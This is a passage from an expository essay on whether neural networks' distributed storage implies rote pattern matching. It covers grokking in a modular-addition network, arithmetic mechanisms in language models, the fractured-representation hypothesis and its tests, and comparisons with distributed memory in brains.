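The best-known example of a general procedure in distributed weights comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After roughly 10,000 passes through these pairs, the network answered nearly all of the others correctly.

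They examined the weights and activations and found that the network places numbers around a circle and adds them by combining rotations. The procedure is easier to follow with a modulus of 7. One step is then a seventh of a full turn, or an angle of w = 2π/7. The number 5 becomes a rotation of five steps and 4 a rotation of four. The two rotations together make nine steps, which end at the same point as two steps.

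The network represents each rotation by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 5, the cosine and sine are about −0.22 and −0.97. For 4, they are −0.90 and −0.43. The angle-addition identities combine these into −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine for 2, so the network can compute 5 + 4 modulo 7 without looking up the answer.

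It then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. The network repeats the calculation at several frequencies, meaning that each step covers a different multiple of w, and adds up the scores. Here are the scores for 5 + 4 with one frequency, and with a second at which each step is twice as large:

| Possible answer | Score with one frequency | Total with two |
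|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more with a modulus of 113, because the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 with only one. The trained network used five frequencies.

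A procedure can describe a network well without being the one the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues tested this one by altering the network's computations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all the others together reduced the loss by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 feed-forward neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy didn't change. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

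No weight or neuron is reserved for a particular sum, and every sum uses all five frequencies, so the storage is distributed with respect to sums. It is more localised with respect to frequencies, because most neurons deal mainly with one. Like the program, this network divides naturally into parts of a procedure, and someone looking for individual facts wouldn't find them.

The network was also doing more than pattern matching by substitution. Replacing one number in a sum with a different one always changes the answer, so no two numbers are equivalent in Chang and colleagues' sense. Coverage therefore contains only the training pairs, and every new pair the network answered correctly was outside coverage.

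### The same network before it could add

During the first 1,400 passes of training, this network memorised the training pairs and did badly on all the others. It developed the trigonometric procedure gradually over the next 8,000 passes, but its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only later, as it lost the memorised solution. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats memorising and generalising as two solutions that can exist in one network.

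The network learned both solutions in the same layers and from the same examples, so describing it as a set of shared weights would have been equally true before and after it learned to add. Nanda and colleagues found that the change from memorisation to the trigonometric procedure depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, or on some other form of regularisation. The trigonometric procedure could handle the task with smaller weights than memorisation needed. Without regularisation, the networks never learned to generalise on this task.

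*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes research in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same sums.

A network can also contain a general procedure that is hard to recognise. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks that learned modular multiplication by turning it into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 6 equals 3³ and 4 equals 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷. Since 3⁶ equals 1, the answer is 3. When researchers used tools developed for addition, the networks' activity seemed spread over every frequency, and they suspected a less orderly method. Once the analysis used the exponents instead of the numbers themselves, the activity fell into a few clear frequencies.

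### How language models do arithmetic

The modular addition network had a single task. Researchers disagree about whether language models trained on general text do arithmetic with an algorithm or with a collection of narrow rules.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with narrow rules. They tested four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of the model's performance on these tasks.

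Many of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. For 226 − 68, one active neuron makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely. Another heuristic might do the same for answers ending in 8, which would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a third for answers below 160, which would leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both memorisation and a robust algorithm.

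They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Switching off all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29%, from a starting point of 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics relevant to the same problem reduced accuracy much more. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly lower.

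Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models add using an algorithm. They studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the closely related Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that each model represents a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a line with four circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position of 47 on the first three circles shows that it is odd, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and ends in 7. On the fourth, it lies 47 hundredths of the way round.

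One test of whether GPT-J used the helix was to give it a sum with a different first number and then insert activations for the original number. Inserting the real activations raised the correct answer's raw score by 8.34. Activations calculated from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. Some layers combined the helices for the two numbers into one for their sum, and later layers turned this into an answer.

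However, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the operation that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but accept that this may be only one of several methods. Their formula also explained multiplication and division less well than addition. The evidence for a helical representation is therefore stronger than the evidence for a complete algorithm.

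The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron that favours answers ending in 8 as a heuristic, but it also tracks position on a circle with a period of 10. A collection of rules about remainders and ranges can determine every sum exactly if the rules are complete and reliable. The disagreement is about how the parts work together and whether to call an organised but unreliable set of rules an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say the circular features are only part of a larger mechanism, and they may well be right for the four operations taken together.

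A model can follow a general procedure and still give wrong answers if it carries out the steps imprecisely. GPT-J's score of 80.5% on the sums in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test therefore doesn't rule out a general procedure. *Close enough?* (2026) describes evidence from Wen and colleagues that errors in long additions tend to be off by one. These errors occur when noise pushes an internal carry signal, the equivalent of the carried 1 in written addition, across a digit boundary.

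### One addition mechanism for numbers and months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, have since tested whether a model uses the same addition mechanism for different kinds of question. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places round it.

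Researchers moved a model's activations between addition problems and questions about months. Activations from "6+8=" often made the model answer an unrelated question about months with "February", the month that corresponds to 14. In the other direction, over 60% of transfers made the model answer an addition problem with the sum from a question about months. This figure counts 114 as a correct result for 14. The activations distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. The model had often added correctly even when it named the wrong month. On questions it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, 63% of transfers produced the right sum.

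Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, which the model also used for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. These neurons form groups that handle different periods, so the mechanism combines the clusters of specialised neurons found by Nikankin and colleagues with the circles found by Kantamneni and Tegmark. The intermediate sum of 14 is also strong evidence against purely rote recall of the calendar, because looking up the answer in a memorised list of months would not require it.

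The procedure has limits. Within one cycle, the model answered 82% of the questions about months correctly, and most errors came when the answer passed the end of the year. It could not do explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24. Asking in other ways may also engage different parts of a model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a set of attention connections carrying numbers forward in plain sums was not enough for word problems or code.

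### How far the small networks matter

A sceptic might say that a network trained only to add modulo 113 is no evidence about language models. Nikankin and colleagues say it is unclear whether results from such small, specialised networks extend to larger ones. The small network's training was also very different from training on ordinary text. It went through the same 30% of all possible inputs thousands of times, with a strong penalty on large weights.

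The objection is right about the details. The small network moves round a circle of 113 numbers, but it would have been wrong to expect Llama to move round a circle of twelve months in the same way. The training set-up can also affect whether circles appear. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained only on addition, whether circles appear depends on how the software splits numbers into tokens. When an answer takes several tokens, the model has to work out sums modulo 1,000, which leads to circular representations. When it takes a single token, several strategies work, and which representation develops depends partly on chance and the optimisation algorithm.

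But the objection doesn't justify inferring rote use from distributed storage. That inference is supposed to follow from the nature of distributed storage, so a counterexample in a small model refutes it as well as one in a large model would. Someone could restrict the claim to large language models, but would then need to name a property of these models, other than distributed storage, that makes them rote. The months experiment would still count against the narrower claim, because a large model in that experiment used the same distributed representation of sums for several kinds of question.

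### Whether storage could still be a clue

These examples don't rule out a statistical link. Distributed storage could still make general procedures less likely, and a few examples chosen because they differ can't show how often each combination occurs.

The modular addition network provides some evidence that how knowledge is stored is linked to how it is used. As the network lost its memorised solution, its weights became concentrated in fewer frequencies, so a measure of how spread out they were would have tracked the shift from memorisation to a general procedure. But that measure depends on how researchers describe the weights. The multiplication networks' weights looked spread out until the analysis used exponents, although the networks' procedure was general all along. Researchers had to work out much of the procedure to find the most revealing description, and by then they no longer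 needed the storage pattern to determine whether the network was calculating answers or recalling them.

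## Whether training splits one concept into many disconnected pieces

A network can spread a concept over thousands of weights and still use it the same way every time. It can also handle the concept with a separate mechanism for each kind of case, which would be a better reason than distributed storage to doubt that it understands the concept. Davies's test for tacit knowledge of a rule is whether one mechanism is responsible for all the behaviour that fits the rule. A network with distributed storage can pass this test, but a network that uses separate mechanisms fails it, even if all its answers are right.

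In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues suspect that ordinary training tends to split what should be one concept, such as how to add numbers, into disconnected pieces that work in different contexts. Under their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, these pieces then become entangled with pieces of other concepts, so that things that should vary independently affect each other. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage in the background.

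The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each ability and keeps independent abilities separate. Kumar and colleagues compare it to software in which a programmer writes each function once instead of pasting slightly different copies into many files. The optimism in their title is the belief that good representations develop without special effort as models grow and perform better.

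### A split that no output reveals

The function y = |x|, whose graph is a V, shows what a fracture changes. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use it to explain how one weight can control both sides of a symmetrical pattern. Here are two small networks that compute it:

Unified: y = k(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

Fractured: y = a ReLU(x) + b ReLU(−x)

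If k, a and b are all 1, the two networks give the same output for every input. Now suppose that new training data, all with positive x, have a slope of 2. Training raises k to 2 in the unified network, so its output for −3 changes from 3 to 6. In the fractured network, training raises only a, so the output for −3 stays at 3. If the same slope applies to both sides, the unified network has learned it for negative numbers without seeing any, while the fractured network has to learn it again. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar case where a model has one mechanism for the arithmetic in calculus and another for the arithmetic in physics. A better method of arithmetic learned in calculus would not help it with physics.

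But if the two sides of the V only happened to match, it would be correct to treat them separately, as the fractured network does. Lehman and Stanley note that the same data can nearly always be unified in several equally plausible ways. For instance, a V seen only between −1 and 1 could also be part of a repeating zigzag. So whether a split counts as a fracture depends on which regularities are real, and the training data may not be enough to determine that.

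### Two networks that draw the same skull

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures much as people breed dogs. Each picture came from its own small neural network. The network took a pixel's horizontal coordinate x, vertical coordinate y and distance d from the centre, and returned the pixel's colour. Running it for every pixel produced the whole picture.

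Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked. The software then altered and combined the networks behind those pictures to make the next 15, sometimes adding neurons. It had no target picture. One line of descent eventually led to a picture of a skull. Its ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th rounds, long before any of them looked like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to draw the same skull. They first rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. The second network had the same layout but started with random weights, and they trained it by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. After 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels, its picture looked the same as the original.

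Every neuron in these networks produces a number for each pixel, so researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. These pictures show where symmetry comes from. Some Picbreeder neurons apply the function 2e^(−x²) − 1, which gives about 0.56 whether x is 0.5 or −0.5. Later neurons that receive only this value, y and d produce the same output at mirrored points on the left and right, so their pictures are symmetric.

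In the evolved skull network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The layered version contains only 24 distinct pictures, and the other neurons mostly pass copies along. In the trained network, the neurons show a disorganised patchwork, and the two sides of the image don't match until the output layer.

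The researchers also swept individual weights, changing one weight gradually and redrawing the picture at each step. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In the trained network, every sweep distorted the skull in ways that made no sense as changes to a face. The published examples were chosen to show both networks at their best, but the researchers also released the full set. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, whereas weights in the trained network that change the apple's size also change its stem.

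Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull an "imposter" because it looks as if the network represents a symmetrical face when it does not. Ordinary tests cannot reveal this, because the picture is right at every pixel and training covered every pixel, so the network has no new inputs to fail on. The difference appears only when someone changes the weights.

Splitting a concept into disconnected pieces should matter when a network has to learn something new. Lehman and Stanley tested this by repeatedly training networks on part of their input range, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back to the original. For a V-shaped pattern, they trained on positive inputs and measured errors on negative ones. Unified networks forgot much less than ordinary trained ones if the variation suited the way they had unified the pattern. Even a unified network could break if the new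 slope was too far from the old one.

This result is better evidence of entanglement than of fracture. The fractured network for |x| above would forget nothing in this test, because training on positive inputs never changes b. Ordinary networks forget because the weights that handle one side also affect the other.

### How much a skull can show

Kumar and colleagues treat each pixel position in a picture as an input and its colour as the output. The whole picture therefore corresponds to everything a language model would say in response to every possible prompt, rather than to a single answer. This is their reply to the obvious objection that one picture is a poor model of a system that has learned from an enormous body of text.

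This makes the analogy better, but an important difference remains. The skull network only had to fit inputs that it saw at every training step, so handling left and right separately did little harm to its performance. A language model constantly receives sentences it hasn't seen before, and one mechanism for addition could improve its predictions in many contexts. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples might lead a network to unify a concept, and suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then many more. But they doubt that more data would be enough at the frontiers of knowledge, where by definition little data exists.

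Another objection is that the trained network may be orderly in a way that its individual neurons don't reveal. As an earlier example showed, rotating two features by 45° can make a simple code look mixed. To check, the researchers redrew each layer using its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The pictures looked slightly more organised, but still far less organised than the evolved network's.

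They also changed weights along random directions, which does not depend on any particular choice of axes. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still lost its structure. This is more convincing than the neuron pictures. Networks that had learned modular multiplication also looked disorderly until researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, which no rotation of the neurons would have done. The weight sweeps avoid this problem because they show how the output changes, regardless of how anyone labels the network's internal states.

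The skull example doesn't show that gradient descent must cause fracture, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that it must. They cite earlier work by Woolley and Stanley in which evolving networks towards a fixed target picture produced much larger networks than those Picbreeder's visitors had found. They suspect that pursuing one target directly matters more than whether the search uses evolution or gradient descent.

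Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can do better. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained most of its weights. Some of its neurons then developed symmetrical patterns. In another experiment, they repeatedly removed neurons that closely duplicated others in the same layer, retraining the network after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical features.

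Do and colleagues scored the results by changing each weight slightly and using an image-interpreting model to check whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score was the share of weights that passed, and it peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture. However, a weight that barely affects the picture also passes, so a high score doesn't prove that the network has reusable parts. They acknowledge that the measure is imperfect.

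Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, took a different approach and rewarded regular patterns directly. They added a second network that compresses the main network's activations and tries to rebuild them. The main network then has to lower the total

L = L_task + λL_rebuild

where L_task is its error on the task, L_rebuild is the second network's error and λ sets how much the second error counts. In one version, the second network had to squeeze a neuron's activity at all 65,536 pixels through just two numbers. A symmetrical pattern is easier to compress than an irregular patchwork, and networks trained in this way drew the butterfly with visibly more regular parts.

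The method also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97. Combined with weight decay, the median run with the method needed about a twelfth as much training to generalise as the median run without it. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that better representations may not require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. But regular patterns are not always reusable. Kumar and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the most compact way to draw a skull might not include separate control of its mouth.

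### Pencils, chickens and extra thumbs

Kumar and colleagues also looked for signs of fracture in what language models say. They told GPT-3, a model from 2020, that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things they had. It correctly answered 9 all three times they tried, but when they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. They call this clear evidence that GPT-3 used different algorithms for the two sums.

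Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-4, released in 2023, answered the question correctly with every kind of object. Nobody seems to have published the same test on models from 2026, but they are several generations newer than GPT-4 and probably don't make the earlier mistake either.

Even for GPT-3, the inference is weak. A model can add correctly and still give a wrong answer, as Llama-3.1-8B often did with months. GPT-3 might likewise have had one mechanism for addition but passed it the wrong numbers when the question was about animals, and six answers can't show whether it did.

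Some of their examples involve newer models, though these are no longer current either. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a sequence, but it failed all three times when asked to do the same with the words in "I am coming for tomorrow that way." In two of its answers, it made the required changes but also changed "am" to "are". The tasks differ slightly because replacing "I" with "you" or "we" makes "am" ungrammatical, while replacing a number in a sequence creates no such problem. Kumar and colleagues read the extra change as a sign that following instructions was entangled with grammar. Their reading is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model had separate procedures for replacing numbers and words.

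Researchers asked GPT-4o's image generator to draw hands with an extra thumb, and it always succeeded with a man's hand but never with an ape's. They conclude that it could add a thumb but could not apply this ability to apes. However, it may have learned what human hands with an extra thumb look like without ever forming a general concept of adding one. In that case, training had no unified concept to break up.

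GPT-4's correct sums don't prove that it has a unified concept of addition. It may still have separate mechanisms that now cover more cases, just as the trained skull network gets both sides of the face right. Or it may have unified them, perhaps through grokking, in which a network switches late in training from memorising to using a general procedure, as the modular addition network did. Kumar and colleagues consider both possibilities.

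If a model can answer correctly even when training has split a concept into pieces, its behaviour alone can't rule out a split. Behaviour can't confirm a split either, since a unified mechanism can fail in some contexts for other reasons. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues more generally that two systems with different internal mechanisms can agree even when someone intervenes on every externally visible variable. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene on the internal variables.

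### Evidence from inside transformers

Research on how transformers work internally has found both fracture and reuse. A small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board. According to Kumar and colleagues, later work found that it updated this record with many narrow rules. One applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. Othello has one rule for flipping pieces for the whole board, so these narrow rules look like a real fracture. Chang and colleagues found that their small transformers also split one intermediate state into several versions when a variable affected the answer in two ways.

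Kumar and colleagues also count heuristics in arithmetic as evidence of fracture, but these may instead reflect a division of labour. They cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, for the finding that Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating that the answer is around 92. The estimate alone can't produce 95, so another part of the model must help determine the exact answer. The model's concept of addition would be fractured if it had one adder for prices and a separate one for dates, but not if the two parts do different jobs and work together on every sum.

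The months experiment is the closest thing to a test of whether training splits one concept into many disconnected pieces in a language model trained on ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B used the same neurons for calendar questions as for plain sums. This is good evidence of reuse, but it doesn't show that the model would use these neurons for every kind of question about quantities.

A model can also reuse one representation of a thing across different inputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The feature was active for descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", for references in different languages and for images of the bridge. It was most strongly active only when the bridge was present in the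 input. When researchers amplified the feature, the model turned every conversation to the bridge, and even named it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

If the model had represented the bridge separately in each language, a single feature would not have responded to it in all of them. But the researchers found this feature with a sparse autoencoder, which may not recover the model's own features. Even with a shared feature for the bridge, the model may have several mechanisms for recalling facts about it.

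In the most precise test so far, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026, *Transformers learn factored representations*) trained a transformer on artificial sequences generated by five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and a single token stood for the combination of all five. Nothing in the data marked the tokens as having parts.

To predict the next token well, the transformer had to track each of the five processes, which takes two numbers per process. Tracking them separately therefore takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1, or 242. Some of those dimensions matter more than others, so the researchers calculated how many each method would need to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. They got 10 for separate tracking and 135 for joint tracking. The trained transformer needed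 11, and the parts of its activations that tracked different processes were nearly at right angles to each other.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This made the processes harder to separate, so a transformer that tracked them separately would lose useful information. The transformers still started with about 10 dimensions and added more only later in training, when the noise was strong enough to make the extra dimensions worthwhile. The researchers describe their work as a reason for optimism about representations, in reply to Kumar and colleagues.

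Their results are evidence against the claim that training always entangles independent things, at least in small transformers and when the data separates cleanly into parts. They are weaker evidence about fracture, because all five processes ran in every sequence. The transformer never processed one of them in a different context, where it might have built a second mechanism for the same process. Nobody seems to have measured how common fracture is across a full-size language model.

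### Partial understanding

If some concepts in language models are fractured and others are not, it would be misleading to say either that these models understand or that they don't. Two recent philosophical accounts allow for answers in between.

Beckmann and Queloz start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in seeing connections, and they distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of the same thing, as one does with its Golden Gate Bridge feature. It has what they call state-of-the-world understanding if it also connects its concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it finds a rule that ties many facts together and no longer relies on memorising them. A model could reach the first level for bridges without reaching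 the third for arithmetic.

They think language models show signs of all three levels, but in a form very different from human understanding, because models have several mechanisms working in parallel on the same task. If they are right, a model may use both a general rule and crude heuristics to produce its answers, so finding one doesn't show that the other is absent.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. On his account, a system understands some property of a target, such as the motion of a planet, if it has an internal model that captures real regularities in the target, the parts of that model are linked to the target in a stable way, and the system can use the model to make reliable predictions. Following Dennett, he counts a regularity as real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and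 predicts the data much better than chance. A system that has only memorised its data doesn't understand the target at all.

Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis is that deep learning systems often meet these conditions but fall short of the scientific ideal. Their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the target, and they don't explicitly explain complicated behaviour in terms of simpler parts. Their abilities are often divided among fragments that work locally instead of following from a few general principles.

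Calling a network fractured is a weaker criticism than saying it matches patterns by retrieving stored examples. The fractured network for |x| has a correct rule for each side of the V, and each rule works for numbers that never appeared in training. It lacks only the connection between the two sides. Someone who can work out a tip in a restaurant but can't do the same percentage in a maths lesson has a similar gap, and we would normally say they partly understand percentages.

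Freeborn does not apply his hypothesis directly to language models. He says we first need to answer separately whether a model understands language systematically and whether that gives it any understanding of the world that language describes.

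## Distributed storage and pattern matching in people

Human brains also seem to store knowledge in a distributed and overlapping way. If that were enough to make a system a mere pattern matcher, people would be mere pattern matchers too. This is the parity argument:

1. Human knowledge is distributed and entangled.
2. So if distributed, entangled storage makes a system a mere pattern matcher, people are mere pattern matchers.
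3. People are not mere pattern matchers.

Therefore distributed, entangled storage does not make a system a mere pattern matcher.

The argument is logically valid, so a critic has to reject step 1 or step 3. Ramsey, Stich and Garon made a similar concession when they accepted that people have no beliefs if human memory works like their small network. The argument doesn't show that models think as people do, because brains and language models could both have distributed storage and differ in almost everything else.

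### Lashley's rats

The psychologist Karl Lashley spent over 30 years looking for where the brain stores memories. He trained rats to run a maze, removed pieces of cortex that varied in size and location, and tested whether the rats remembered the way. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), he reported that small injuries had little or no lasting effect, while larger ones usually damaged many habits at once. In some experiments the loss depended on how much tissue he had removed and, within wide limits, not on where it came from. He concluded that memory is "a property of the total mass of tissue".

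Lashley was arguing against a theory that treated behaviour as rote and compared the nervous system to a telephone exchange, with a fixed line from each stimulus to each response. But rats that had learned to distinguish white figures on a black background could still do so when he reversed the colours or showed only outlines. A rat with an injured cerebellum might roll through the maze and still take the right path. So Lashley found flexible behaviour in the same animals whose memories he couldn't localise.

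Lashley's evidence for evenly spread memories is weaker than it looks. The online textbook chapter *how are memories stored* points out that a rat in a maze can use many kinds of clue, so losing one leaves it the others. Several localised memories, each for a different clue, could therefore produce the gradual loss he observed. He also allowed that a habit might have its own specialised cells scattered widely through the cortex. Cutting out whole pieces of tissue couldn't distinguish such a habit from one with no cells of its own.

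### Neurons that respond to combinations

Recordings from single neurons give more direct evidence of overlap. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions, often respond to several aspects of a task at once. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues named this "mixed selectivity." *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* explains that the mix of aspects varies from neuron to neuron, so information about any one aspect is distributed over the network.

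Mixing can make a task easier. Suppose a monkey has to press a lever when exactly one of two lights is on. Let a be 1 if the left light is on and 0 if it is off, and let b do the same for the right light. With one neuron for a and another for b, no weighted sum of their activity can pass a threshold in just the right cases. If each light alone is enough to pass it, both together will be too. A third neuron that responds to a + b doesn't help, because the sum could already include that. But a neuron that responds only when both lights are on, and so carries the product ab, solves the problem:

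a + b − 2ab

This is 1 when exactly one light is on and 0 otherwise. The third neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. According to *Neural population coding*, such selectivity lets later brain areas extract many kinds of information with simple weighted sums.

Mixed neurons can also coexist with an abstract code. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex of primates judging whether two numbers were the same. Some neurons responded to combinations of number and decision, and others to only one of these. The population as a whole encoded the decision along a small set of directions that didn't depend on which numbers the animal had seen, and this code generalised to new pairs.

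These studies measured neural activity, which corresponds to activations in a language model. Step 1 also concerns lasting knowledge, which presumably depends on the connections between neurons. Lashley's lesion experiments provide only rough evidence about how that knowledge is stored.

### Corrections that people remember but don't use

People's beliefs can be hard to edit too. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment in which participants read that a waterworks shut down because of dead fish and that a company had dumped toxic chemicals in the water. They then read that there was no evidence against the company, but they still tend to agree that it dumped the chemicals and should take responsibility. A correction usually helps, but *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes that people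 who read one often still believe the false claim more than those who never read the claim.

We don't conclude from this that the readers have no beliefs about the waterworks. Similarly, we need more evidence to conclude that an edited language model has no beliefs when it gives the new answer to a direct question but still reasons from the old fact.

However, the effect is poor evidence for step 1. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* sets out two rival explanations: either people retrieve the false claim without its correction, or they fail to work the correction into their mental model of the event. Neither requires the claim and its correction to share neurons. Retracted claims also don't always persist. Studies of people's impressions of other people have had mixed results, and *Did he or didn’t he?* suggests that a retracted claim may persist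 only when it fits the other information about the person. If that's right, a belief can be hard to remove because it is well connected to other beliefs, and critics say language models lack such connections.

### Erasing one memory in a mouse

Since Lashley's time, neuroscientists have found ways to act on individual cells. Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020) review this work in *Memory engrams*. An engram is the lasting change that an experience leaves in the brain, and engram cells are the cells that carry it.

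In a 2009 experiment, Josselyn's group used a virus to make a few neurons in a mouse's amygdala more excitable, so that a new memory was likely to form in them. The mice then learned that a tone came before an electric shock. When the researchers killed those neurons, the mice no longer froze in fear at the tone, although they could still learn a new fear. Killing a similar number of other neurons did not stop the freezing. In another experiment, Tonegawa's group tagged cells in the hippocampus that were active while mice received shocks in one cage. Shining light on the tagged cells made the mice freeze in a different cage, where they had never been shocked.

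These results suggest that a brain can gain or lose one memory and keep the rest, as in the story of Henry and his car keys. That seems to weaken the parity argument, but the results don't show that each memory has its own location in the brain. According to Josselyn and Tonegawa, a single memory involves groups of cells in many brain regions, which may carry different parts of it, such as where an event happened and the fear it caused. This is close to the possibility that Lashley couldn't rule out.

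The same cells can also serve several memories. When mice learned two fears half an hour to six hours apart, the memories tended to share cells in the amygdala, but not when they learned them 24 hours apart. When researchers trained the mice out of one linked fear, the other faded too. An engineer might see a similar side effect after editing a language model.

Researchers can nevertheless separate memories that share cells. Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018), in *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, studied mice that feared two tones, at 7 kHz and 2 kHz. According to a release from the Japanese research funder JST (2018), they used light to weaken the synapses (the connections between neurons) specific to the 7 kHz memory, and that memory disappeared while the other survived. Yokose, Suzuki and colleagues, in *Overlapping memory trace indispensable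 for linking, but not recalling, individual memories*, found that mice needed the shared cells to link two memories but not to recall either one.

A critic could use this to attack step 1. The counterpart of a synapse is a weight, so if some synapses serve only one memory, brains may be less entangled than language models at the level that matters most for storage. This is a reasonable point, but it makes the difference one of degree, and nobody has measured entanglement the same way in brains and language models. The critic would also need to explain why a system stops being a mere pattern matcher below a certain degree of entanglement. In the small linear memory, either fact could be removed without affecting the other, even though the two facts shared all four weights.

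Findings about a mouse's fear of a tone also may not apply to a person's belief about a waterworks. Josselyn and Tonegawa know of no compelling evidence for engrams in humans at the level of groups of cells. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* adds that researchers have not agreed on a definition of an engram cell.

Even in mice, it can be hard to tell whether a memory is gone. In one experiment, mice given a drug after training showed little fear when they returned to the cage where they had been shocked. But when researchers used light to activate the tagged cells, the mice froze. Josselyn and Tonegawa call such memories silent engrams.

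### How brains limit interference

When memories are stored in overlapping patterns, as many seem to be in brains, a new memory can damage old ones. This often happens in ordinary neural networks. *EPS mid-career prize*, a review of how people learn words, describes a network that has learned to recognise a large vocabulary. Training it on a single new word can overwrite other words that use the same weights, a problem called catastrophic interference. People can learn a word quickly without losing their other words, so the review infers that they must have more than a network of this kind.

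According to complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus learns quickly and stores even similar experiences as distinct patterns, while the neocortex learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns that capture what experiences have in common. *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation and retrieval* explains that the hippocampus then gradually passes experiences to the neocortex, mixing old with new, for example during sleep.

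The hippocampus can keep patterns distinct by activating only a few cells at a time. Suppose two memories each use k cells, chosen at random from N. On average they share

k²/N

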